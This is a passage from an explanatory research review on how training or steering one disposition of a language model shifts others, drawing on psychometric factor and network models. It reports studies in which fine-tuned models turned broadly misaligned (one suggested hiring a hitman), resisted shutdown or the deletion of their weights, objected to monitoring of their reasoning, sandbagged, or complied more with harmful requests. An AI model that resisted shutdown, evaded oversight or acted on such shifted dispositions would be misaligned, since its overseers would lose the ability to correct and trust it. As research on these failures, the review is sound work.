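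On the right, the sum $x_+$ is no longer squared, so the first exponential splits into a separate term for each behaviour, each depending on the new variable $\theta$. Given $\theta$, the behaviours are independent, as a factor model assumes. The integral rewrites a network of mutual influences as a hidden variable with a separate effect on each behaviour, without changing anything about the behaviours.

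When the couplings differ, the network needs several latent variables, one for each non-zero eigenvalue of the coupling matrix. *Network Psychometrics*, a 2016 chapter, states the general result that Ising models and item response models with several latent variables give exactly the same probabilities for the observed answers. The loadings aren't unique, however, because the diagonal of the coupling matrix is arbitrary, and different choices give very different loadings but the same predictions. Marsman and colleagues therefore advise interpreting individual loadings cautiously.

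Selection can produce the same data as a network or a latent factor. If a case's pattern of behaviours affects whether it enters the table, the behaviours can correlate there even if they have no common cause and don't influence each other. Marsman and colleagues describe a selection rule that reproduces the Ising model exactly. Tables of language models may well have this problem, because they usually contain only models that developers chose to release.

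### What observational data can still rule out

Equivalent models are not always equally believable. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that a simple structure in one framework often becomes a strange restriction in the other. For example, a single factor behind 24 dispositions has 24 loadings, which determine all 276 edges of the equivalent network. If those edges were separate causal influences, they would be unlikely to follow such a pattern by chance.

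Translating a network into a factor model can be just as odd. In the earlier chain, the correlations were 0.6 between warmth and sycophancy, 0.5 between sycophancy and risk-taking, and 0.3 between warmth and risk-taking. One factor can reproduce these only with loadings of 0.6 for warmth, 1.0 for sycophancy and 0.5 for risk-taking. A loading of 1.0 leaves no variance specific to sycophancy, so the supposed hidden cause is sycophancy itself, measured without error.

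A single factor also requires each partial correlation to lie between zero and the plain correlation, as van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp showed in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2018). In the four-disposition example, 0.25 lies between zero and 0.49. In the earlier case where warmth and risk-taking both raise sycophancy, warmth and risk-taking have a plain correlation of zero and a partial correlation of −0.43, which no single factor allows. Researchers can run this check on any table large enough to estimate partial correlations well. It can rule out a single factor, but passing it isn't evidence against a network, because a network can satisfy the same restriction.

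The distribution of scores can also help tell the two models apart. Factor models usually assume that the latent variable follows a normal distribution, with most cases near the middle. In an Ising network with strong couplings, each behaviour makes the others more likely, so cases cluster at the extremes, with nearly all the behaviours or nearly none. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases at a time from networks of 20 equally coupled behaviours. A one-factor model with a normal latent variable fitted well up to a coupling of about 0.027 (with behaviours coded as +1 or −1), but by about 0.033 the misfit was statistically significant.

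Armanetti and colleagues found something similar in real questionnaires. In the most polarising of their eleven datasets, the scores had more than one peak, and only the network models reproduced this. Their factor analysis assumed normality, which made the comparison a little unfair. When Marsman and colleagues let the latent variable's distribution have two peaks, the factor model fitted the strongly coupled data much better. Two peaks are therefore evidence against a *normally distributed* factor, and a language model that switches between two personas could produce them without any network.

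### Holding one disposition up

Experiments can distinguish the two explanations more directly. Marsman and colleagues write that intervening on one indicator changes the others if the indicators form a causal network, but not if they only share a cause.

Take the four dispositions with loadings of 0.7, and suppose a developer holds warmth 1 SD above its usual level. In the network version, assume that each edge is causal and equally strong in both directions. Each of the other three dispositions first rises by 0.25 SD because of warmth. They then push one another up, to 0.37, then 0.43, then 0.46, and settle where

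$$x = 0.2475\,(1 + 2x), \qquad \text{so} \quad x = 0.49.$$

This equals the plain correlation because, in a symmetric network with linear effects, the total effect of one disposition on another, through every path, is the same as their correlation when the scores are measured in standard deviations. The edge of 0.25 covers only the direct effect, so a developer who forecasts spillover from edges needs to add the indirect paths as well.

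In the factor version, the other three dispositions, including eagerness to please, don't move, because warmth has risen through something specific to warmth. If the developer raises the factor by 1 SD instead, all four dispositions rise by 0.7 SD. If the loadings were unequal, each disposition would rise in proportion to its loading.

### Why spillover alone does not settle it

It would be convenient if finding any spillover at all proved the network right. Unfortunately, no one knows how to change one disposition of a language model and guarantee that nothing behind it changes. Fine-tuning on warm replies adjusts parameters that many behaviours share, so it may well increase eagerness to please and reach sycophancy that way. The result then depends on how much of the increase in warmth came through the factor:

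| How warmth rises by 1 SD | Rise in each of the other three |
|---|---|
| Symmetric network | 0.49 SD |
| Factor model, none of it through the factor | 0 |
| Factor model, 49% of it through the factor | 0.49 SD |
| Factor model, all of it through the factor | 1.00 SD |

The third row matches the network exactly. The factor rises by 0.7 SD, which adds 0.49 to each of the four dispositions, and the remaining 0.51 of the increase in warmth is specific to warmth.

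Warmth is evidence of eagerness to please, so cases that happen to be 1 SD warmer than average are, on average, 0.7 SD more eager to please. A language model has learned to predict text, so it may treat a few warm examples in its prompt as evidence about the kind of character who is speaking, and act like that character in other ways too. Its eagerness to please would then rise by roughly what the correlation predicts, even though warmth didn't cause the rise.

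Another difficulty is that the experiment works only if the dispositions don't influence the factor in return, as Marsman and colleagues note. In a long conversation, the dispositions might do so, because a warm reply stays in the context and could make the language model more eager to please in its next reply. Holding warmth up would then raise the other dispositions even if a latent factor explained them, and the two explanations would again make the same prediction.

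The size of the spillover can sometimes distinguish the two models. In the symmetric network, dividing each spillover by how far the intervention moved its own target gives the same result, 0.49, from warmth to sycophancy and from sycophancy to warmth. In the factor version the two results can differ, because one set of training data may act on the factor more than another. If warmth raised sycophancy by 0.8 per SD and sycophancy raised warmth by 0.1, a symmetric network would be a poor explanation. Hunter and colleagues found weak agreement between the two directions after supervised fine-tuning, which is evidence against a symmetric network, though measurement noise could account for some of the disagreement.

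### A test based on signs

Comparing only the direction of the two spillovers gives a test that both simple explanations can fail. The derivation doesn't come from the literature, so its assumptions need some care.

Start with one factor, and let $a_A$ be how far the intervention on disposition A moves it. The spillovers between A and B are then

$$S(A \to B) = a_A \lambda_B, \qquad S(B \to A) = a_B \lambda_A.$$

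Suppose every intervention raises its own target, and does so through the factor. Then $a_A\lambda_A$ and $a_B\lambda_B$ are both positive. Multiplying the two spillovers gives

$$S(A \to B)\,S(B \to A) = (a_A\lambda_A)(a_B\lambda_B) > 0,$$

so they must have the same sign. If training for warmth raises sycophancy, training for sycophancy must raise warmth. If caution loads negatively on the factor, training for warmth lowers caution and training for caution lowers warmth.

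A symmetric network makes the same prediction as a latent-factor model, but for a different reason. If interventions on A and B raise their own targets by $s_A$ and $s_B$ standard deviations, then the spillovers are $S(A \to B) = s_A r_{AB}$ and $S(B \to A) = s_B r_{AB}$, which both have the sign of the correlation $r_{AB}$.

Opposite signs are therefore evidence against both a single factor and a symmetric network. Directed links can easily explain them. Warmth might increase sycophancy because a language model that is being friendly tends to avoid contradicting the user, while sycophancy might reduce warmth because the model replaces personal attention with quick agreement.

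Two factors can explain them as well. In the following invented example, warmth loads 0.8 on friendliness and 0.3 on carefulness, while sycophancy loads 0.6 on friendliness and −0.5 on carefulness:

| Training | Friendliness | Carefulness | Warmth | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For warmth | +1.0 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.60 |
| For sycophancy | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.14 | +0.62 |

Suppose training for warmth raises sycophancy, but training for sycophancy lowers warmth because it works mainly by making the language model careless. In this example, neither disposition acts on the other. The example isn't far-fetched, because a factor analysis of the altered copies made by Hunter and colleagues yielded three factors rather than one.

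Three things could produce opposite signs even if one of the simple explanations were right:

- Noise. If both true spillovers are positive but only as large as their standard errors, the measured signs will differ about 27% of the time. At twice the standard error this falls to about 4%, so it makes sense to count only pairs with two clear shifts.
- Drift, which is the shift that follows almost any fine-tuning, whatever its target. If fine-tuning generally raises sycophancy and lowers caution, the two spillovers between them may have opposite signs for that reason alone. Subtracting the shift from a control run on neutral data would help. Subtracting the average of all the interventions is riskier, because if most of them raised the common factor, this would remove part of the effect that the test is looking for.
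- Training data that raises its target directly but moves the factor the other way. Examples of curt, cold agreement might increase sycophancy while reducing eagerness to please. In that case sycophancy would have opposite signs with nearly every other disposition related to the factor, so the exceptions would all involve the same intervention instead of being scattered across the spillover matrix.

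A similar argument can separate one factor from a symmetric network. Under one factor, the sign for any pair of dispositions A and B is the sign of $\lambda_A\lambda_B$. Among three dispositions, each loading appears in two pairs, so the product of the three signs must be positive. Suppose warmth and sycophancy raise each other, sycophancy and risk-taking raise each other, but warmth and risk-taking lower each other. A symmetric network can produce this pattern, for instance with correlations of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, but one factor cannot. A model with several factors can also produce it, so results that pass the pairwise test and fail this one would not by themselves establish a network.

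### Combining the two

Kistermann and colleagues describe two kinds of model that combine factors and networks. Latent network modelling puts the edges between factors, so friendliness and carefulness, for example, could be directly connected. Residual network modelling keeps the factors as causes of the dispositions and adds edges between dispositions for the correlations that the factors don't explain.

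The second hybrid seems especially suitable for language models. A general factor could represent how thoroughly a developer trained a model, and an extra edge could represent a closer relation between warmth and sycophancy. A developer would then expect any intervention that reached the factor to cause a broad change, plus a local one along the edge. But a hybrid has more parameters to estimate and can fit more patterns by chance.

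### A general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden provide the most direct evidence for a broad factor in language models. In a study published in February 2026, they tested 24 frontier models on 37 behaviours, using 904 scenarios that put the models under pressure, often over several turns of conversation. In one scenario, a user asks for help with the financial projections of a business that loses money on every customer. If the model objects, the user claims experience at a prestigious start-up programme and asks again. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the replies from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better behaviour. Its grades correlated 0.84 with the average grades of human raters on 50 scenarios.

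Petrova and Burden dropped 27 scenarios in which every language model received the same score. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 behaviour scores that varies most across models, then the most variable sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54.

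To check how much of this could be chance, they used parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random data. The first component had an eigenvalue of 22.28, so it accounted for as much variance as about 22 of the 37 behaviours. The threshold from random data was 5.34, which no other component reached. This is strong evidence for the first component, even with so few language models. It is weaker evidence that there is only one. The first component uses up most of the variance, and random data has no such dominant component, so the threshold is rather hard for a second component to reach.

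Petrova and Burden call the result a general alignment factor and compare it to *g* in intelligence research. They acknowledge that having fewer models than behaviours rules out the standard checks of sample adequacy, and that the structure may not be stable. A principal component only summarises the scores, so treating it as a cause of them requires an assumption that the analysis doesn't test.

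Behaviours differ greatly in how closely they follow the component. Resistance to strategic deception had a loading of 0.96 and resistance to sycophancy 0.89, while sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) had 0.23. Self-preservation had the only negative loading, −0.11.

Self-preservation's negative loading on the general factor is weak evidence of a relationship, and it is probably safest to treat the two as unrelated in this sample. With 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and any other behaviour was −0.26. Petrova and Burden take the loading to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation, but their scoring suggests the opposite. In their example, a user asks the language model whether it would want its kill switch removed, and the highest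 score goes to a reply that clearly supports keeping it. A high score therefore means accepting shutdown, so the negative loading, if it were reliable, would mean that models which behave better in general accept shutdown slightly less.

More capable models tend to behave better, which accounts for part of the pattern but doesn't seem to explain all of it. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, capability correlated 0.72 with the general factor. If capability is related to each behaviour only through that factor, holding capability constant would reduce the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.36.

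Petrova and Burden acknowledge that much of the rest could come from the differences between developers mentioned earlier. In research on mental disorders, van Bork and co-authors criticised a similar inference, from finding a general factor to concluding that it reflects a real common cause. The competing models were almost indistinguishable statistically but had radically different interpretations, so small chance differences between samples could determine which theory a researcher adopted.

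Petrova and Burden suggest that training on one behaviour may improve others. If the factor is a real cause inside each language model and training affects it, then training on any third behaviour should improve resistance to sycophancy nearly four times as much as resistance to sandbagging, measured in standard deviations (the loadings are 0.89 and 0.23). The network equivalent of the factor predicts the same ratio, so a clearly different result would count against both. But the loadings describe differences *between* language models, and the relationships within one of them may be quite different, as with the fast typists.

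## When training or prompting changes one disposition, which others move?

The question arose from a few experiments in which researchers changed one thing about a language model and something apparently unrelated changed too. Testing the network predictions requires changing many dispositions one at a time and measuring all the others, which researchers did only later.

### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers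 to these questions. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

The controls are more informative than the headline number. Training on the same insecure code did not make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the examples explicitly asked for such code, for instance to teach a class, so the code alone can't explain the result. Another version, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code version usually still refused such requests. This counts against the idea of a single misalignment factor, because each kind of training changed something that the other left mostly unchanged.

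In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight language models on 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on topics outside the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control versions on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

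They then compared fine-tuned versions that had given the same share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. If one factor drove all eight behaviours in fixed proportions, versions with the same share of misaligned answers should have scored similarly on each behaviour. However, some pairs involve two different language models, and the proportions might differ between them. On average across the eight language models, the insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

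The effect can also depend on details that hardly seem relevant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned language models that appeared to recover after only a few good examples, largely because of the length of the example answers. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A forecast based only on the meaning of the training data would miss the influence of length.

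### Warmth and claimed consciousness

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models on warmer rewrites of 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. After training, the models' error rate on factual questions rose by 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the language models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Something about the warm style therefore seems to have caused the increase, although the two sets of rewrites may have differed in more than warmth. The unchanged refusal rate is less informative because the researchers deliberately included refusals in the training data, which may have kept the rate from changing.

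Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to claim that they are conscious. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) report in *When AI Says It Feels* that the models then objected to people monitoring their reasoning, expressed sadness about shutdown, and said they wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. None of these preferences appeared in the training text. The shifts were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

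In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that language models became more protective of the specific thing they were trained to identify with. They trained versions of five language models to each identify with one thing, such as the model's weights, the running process or the whole model family. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version stated only what "I" refers to and expressed no preferences. The versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. For the other four identities, the corresponding increase ranged from 8 to 52 points.

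Models' resistance to ending things they did not identify with fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. "Self-preservation" may therefore be too broad a label for one node, because different kinds of it can move in opposite directions.

### Changing 24 dispositions one at a time

Single experiments are a poor guide to how common spillover is, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising result than a finding that two dispositions don't affect each other. Hunter and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring every pair among 24 dispositions. These included traits from personality psychology, such as narcissism and agreeableness, dispositions from AI safety, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, as well as ethical frameworks and styles of reasoning.

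They used three language models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They tried to raise each disposition in four ways:

- a system prompt that asked for it (not used with the base version);
- eight example answers in the prompt (not used with Nemotron);
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations;
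- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that here compared eight answers to each question with one another.

A test question about power-seeking may also reveal narcissism, so Hunter and colleagues scored every reference answer on every other disposition and replaced questions that overlapped too much. Before scoring, the judge, GPT-5.6-luna, discarded answers that gave no evidence about the disposition.

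If $s_p$ is the score (from 0 to 100) on question $p$ and $n$ is the number of questions, the overall score for disposition B is

$$\text{score}_B = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\log\frac{s_p+0.5}{100.5-s_p}.$$

Here $\sigma_B$ is the usual spread of these logarithms across answers. Because of the logarithm, a change from 1 to 3 adds 0.87 to the sum, while a change from 50 to 60 adds 0.40.

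Hunter and colleagues excluded the 24 of 240 interventions that failed to raise their own target by at least 0.2. Fine-tuning for agreeableness and for caring about the user failed in both Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron, presumably because these assistants already scored high on both. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of making an ordinary assistant warmer.

In the interventions that worked, the average spillover was typically about a quarter of the change in the target (a median ratio of 0.27, ignoring signs). Stronger interventions produced more spillover.

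Several apparently harmless changes raised worrying dispositions in all three language models. These are the averages for supervised fine-tuning:

| Trained disposition | Disposition that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
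| Rule-based (deontological) ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

The link between claimed sentience and self-preservation agrees with Chua and colleagues' result. The smaller numbers are less certain, because Hunter and colleagues ran each intervention with only one random seed. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 answers and agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.92), but human raters only did spot-checks.

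The shifts that Hunter and colleagues measured may not all appear in everyday use, because they ran Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the same model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model became steadily more misaligned as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until 90% of the training examples were harmful.

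### Drift

Some of the shifts in the table are drift, which would have occurred whatever the target. Hunter and colleagues measure it for each disposition as its average change across all the fine-tuning runs that targeted something else. We can write

$$S(A \to B) = d_B + e_{AB},$$

where $d_B$ is the drift of disposition B and $e_{AB}$ is the part that depends on the disposition trained.

Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on average across three language models. Drift alone raised it by 0.56 in Qwen3.5-9B, so much of the effect may have little to do with cooperation, although the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because one is an average and the other comes from a single model. Drift may also explain why training for cooperation lowered caring about the user by 0.52, since drift alone lowered it by 0.99 in Qwen3.5-9B.

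To find out what fine-tuning does without a target, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each language model on similar data designed to express "nothing in particular". In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved the same dispositions in the same directions, but by smaller amounts. Compliance rose by 0.15 and caring about the user fell by 0.34. Across all dispositions and language models, the shifts from this neutral training had a correlation of 0.46 with drift.

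The rest of the drift must come from something the targeted datasets shared. They may have changed the language model more than neutral data did, or many of them may have moved the same latent factor.

Fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base version. Across the 24 dispositions, its drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions, so fine-tuning seems to have undone some of the training that made it an assistant. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the related result that drift from fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to disrupt refusals substantially. Avoiding training examples that pulled strongly against the safety training helped only partly, reducing the success rate of harmful requests from 83% to 54% in one setting.

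A control group can remove much of this drift. Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make five small language models express feelings and a will of their own, then compared each with a copy trained to do the opposite, so that damage common to both kinds of training should roughly cancel. The models that expressed feelings were less sycophantic than their counterparts on questions that invite sycophancy, but did worse on a test of truthfulness.

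### How well can anyone forecast spillover?

Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting the effects of supervised fine-tuning. They scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the measured spillover. The correlation is 1 if the forecast ranks every cell correctly and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

| Forecast of the spillover from A to B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
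| The same fine-tuning in the other two language models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for A in the same language model | 0.58 |
| Drift, ignoring A altogether | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for A in the same language model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from a description of the experiment | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The language model's own prediction | 0.24 |
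| The measured spillover from B to A | 0.18 |

Hunter and colleagues didn't estimate a network of partial correlations. But the results show how much spread such a network would have to predict, and whether undirected edges could predict it.

Drift is the baseline a network needs to beat. It forecasts the same change in B whichever disposition the developer trains, so it is equivalent to a network with no edges. A network that scored 0.50 on this test might look impressive, but it would do worse than drift, which uses only a list of 24 averages.

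A network's edges could still explain some of the variation in spillover that drift does not. A correlation of 0.58 means that drift accounts for about 0.58², or 34%, of that variation. The correlation between any two of the three language models was about 0.69, so roughly 69% of the variation is common to them. At least 35% is therefore both common to the language models and dependent on the disposition trained. This estimate is rough because it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. A network estimated on one language model might therefore be useful for another. But all three were trained on the same demonstrations, and some of the similarity between them may come from peculiarities of those texts.

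Spillover also depends on the method used to change a disposition. System prompts are an easy way to preview fine-tuning, and their spillover was very similar across language models (0.83). Spillover from reinforcement learning predicted spillover from fine-tuning less well (0.42), even though both methods targeted the same dispositions. Spillover from putting eight examples in the prompt predicted fine-tuning's well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but badly in the assistant version (0.16). A developer would probably need a separate network for each method.

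The most direct test of undirected edges is whether spillover is symmetric. If all of the 35% were symmetric, spillover from A to B should correlate with spillover from B to A at about 0.35 or more. For fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.18. This could be partly because some interventions moved their targets further than others, which Hunter and colleagues didn't correct for in this comparison. For reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56, so undirected edges may be a tolerable approximation.

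One possible reason for the difference is the training data. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers and the reward depends only on the target disposition. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates 50 answers written mostly by another language model, and no natural answer expresses only one disposition. For example, a spiteful answer may also be badly reasoned, though the reverse need not hold.

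An earlier experiment by the same researchers supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other language models without targeting any disposition. After training on answers from Qwen3-8B, the shifts in Llama's dispositions correlated 0.90 with the differences between Qwen3-8B and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, the latter no better than chance. Some apparent edges may therefore reflect the training answers.

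### Do human traits predict the pattern?

People high in narcissism tend to be low in honesty and humility. If language models learned such patterns from human text, the correlations psychologists have found in people might predict spillover. To test this, Hunter and colleagues matched the dispositions to human traits and gave Claude Opus 5.5 a written summary of how those traits correlate. Claude then placed each disposition on six broad factors and predicted more spillover between dispositions with similar positions. As in an undirected network, the predicted spillover between two dispositions is the same in both directions.

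It reached 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest correlations in humans. Its errors often came from effects that were stronger in one direction than the other. For example, it forecast that training for either honesty and humility or narcissism would lower the other by 0.60. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

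Spitefulness showed the same problem. Training for it raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training for narcissism did not raise spitefulness. Human correlations were also of little use for predicting changes in dispositions without a clear human counterpart. The forecast of spillover onto self-preservation correlated at −0.14 with the results.

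Claude did slightly better, at about 0.35, when it could use any method. Hunter and colleagues also had it assume each of eight specific theories in turn, and none was clearly better than having no theory. The language models were even worse at predicting themselves, getting the direction (up, down or no change) right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude in its best condition.

A language model's activations may contain more information than its answers about itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a language model's activations while it read the test questions, before fine-tuning. They found that these activations could predict how aligned its answers to the same questions would be after fine-tuning.

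### Three factors behind the spillover

The factor analysis by Hunter and colleagues offers a different description of the same results. They used 19 of the 24 dispositions, leaving out those that measure things like reasoning style, and subtracted the average shift for each method, which removes drift. Three factors emerged:

- Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking and sycophancy rose and fell together.
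- Agreeableness and caring about the user moved in the opposite direction to punitiveness and, more weakly, to spitefulness.
- Honesty and humility moved with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The factors accounted for about half of the variance. The researchers compared them across the three language models using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two sets of loadings are. It is 1 when the loadings are proportional, and psychologists usually treat 0.85 or more as a good match. Each factor scored at least 0.92, while only 5% of results from shuffled data reached 0.58. The number of factors is less certain. A standard test supported three in the two Qwen versions and four in Nemotron. It supported only one or two when the analysis was limited to fine-tuning runs that raised a disposition.

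A factor can replicate well and still be useless for some forecasts. Self-preservation was almost unrelated to all three factors (its largest loading was −0.07), although it was the worrying disposition that harmless training raised most often. The factors therefore can't explain why claiming sentience raised it by 1.10. Drift may account for some of this increase. Explaining the rest would require a specific link between the two dispositions, such as an extra edge in the hybrid models described in the last section, or demonstrations of sentience that also implied a wish to continue existing.

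In Ishikawa and colleagues' study, training a language model to express feelings appeared to make it less sycophantic, which also fits the factor model poorly. Sycophancy and claiming sentience both load positively on the first factor, so the training should have made the model more sycophantic if it worked through that factor. However, expressing feelings is not quite the same as claiming sentience, and the two research groups measured sycophancy differently.

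The factors may not correspond to anything simple inside language models either. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues recorded how each fine-tuning run shifted the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base. About half of each shift was common to all runs. After they removed this common part, dispositions with opposite behavioural patterns were no more opposed in the activations than randomly chosen pairs. Only one of that version's six behavioural factors, which they called empathy, showed up in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

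### Personas as a common cause

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a common cause for many of these effects. A language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of character that appear in human text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and fine-tuning on an answer makes the Assistant more like the characters who would have given it.

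Probability theory shows how a narrow example can have a broad effect. For two possible characters, one malicious and one honest,

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Suppose the malicious character starts with a probability of 1%, and leaves an unexplained security hole in half of its programs, while the honest one does so in 1% of them. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The probability of malice is 34% after one such answer and 96% after two. If the user asked for the security hole, however, both characters would provide it and the odds would stay the same. This matches Betley and colleagues' control. (The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning only loosely resembles this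 calculation.)

The persona is a latent factor in the sense used earlier. In this account, writing insecure code doesn't cause malice towards users, because both follow from the kind of character the language model is imitating. The account can also accommodate asymmetry. If most spiteful characters in the training text are ambitious, but most ambitious characters aren't spiteful, then an example of spite is stronger evidence of ambition than an example of ambition is of spite.

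Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, a pattern of activations that became stronger in emergently misaligned versions of the model. The same feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that steering with them still changes the finished assistant's behaviour. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base language model, so the effect doesn't depend on assistant training.

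Hunter and colleagues consider the persona account broadly right but far from complete. If a persona were all that mattered, demonstrations and rewards for the same disposition should select similar characters and have similar side effects, but the correlation between their side effects was only 0.42. Demonstrations may carry evidence about much more than their target, which could explain the difference. But that would also make the theory hard to use, since a developer would need to know everything the training data implies about the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

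So far the theory has been better at explaining spillover afterwards than at forecasting it. It was one of eight theories Hunter and colleagues asked Claude to assume, and it gave Claude no clear advantage over having no theory.

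## Can the side effects of activation steering be forecast?

Researchers can partly forecast the side effects of activation steering before steering anything. Ong and colleagues did so using only a language model's ordinary answers and the activations behind them. They predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall more accurately than how far it would move. Steering is convenient for such tests because it requires no retraining, so a researcher can try dozens of directions in one language model and knows exactly what each one changed.

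### How steering works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each word, every layer produces a long list of activations and passes it to the next layer. To find a direction for thoroughness, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they call for a thorough answer. The language model reads both versions, and the researcher records the activations of one layer at the end of each prompt. The direction is the difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1:

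$$v = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}.$$

Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behaviour. They then added the direction to the same layer's activations at every word of the prompt and the answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\, v.$$

Here $\bar n$ is the typical length of the activations in that layer, so $\alpha = 0.02$ adds a vector 2% as long as a typical activation. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model towards brevity instead.

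### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

The experiment used three open-weight language models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). Most of the 67 behaviours are habits of answering, such as giving examples, asking clarifying questions or commenting code. A smaller group concerns safety, including how strictly the language model refuses borderline requests. The results may therefore not apply to dispositions such as narcissism or power-seeking.

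Ong and colleagues tested each of the 67 directions on 96 prompts, which ranged from "Book me a flight" to questions about hacking techniques. For every prompt, they used five steering strengths and generated four answers at each, for a total of 67 × 96 × 20, or roughly 128,000, answers per language model. They set the range of strengths separately for each direction, stopping before the text became repetitive or incoherent. A larger language model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

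To calculate the spillover from behaviour A to behaviour B, they fitted a straight line for each prompt $p$, relating B's score $s_p$ to the strength of steering on A. They averaged the slopes and multiplied by $w_A$, the width of the range of strengths:

$$\hat\beta_p = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s_p}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}, \qquad S(A \to B) = w_A \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_p \hat\beta_p.$$

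Since the strengths run from negative to positive, damage that is equally bad at both ends cancels out of the slope.

A direction counted as valid only if it moved its target behaviour the intended way. This left 52 valid directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. With 52 directions and 66 other behaviours, there are 3,432 possible side effects, and testing each at the 5% significance level would produce about 170 false positives even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the effects that pass.

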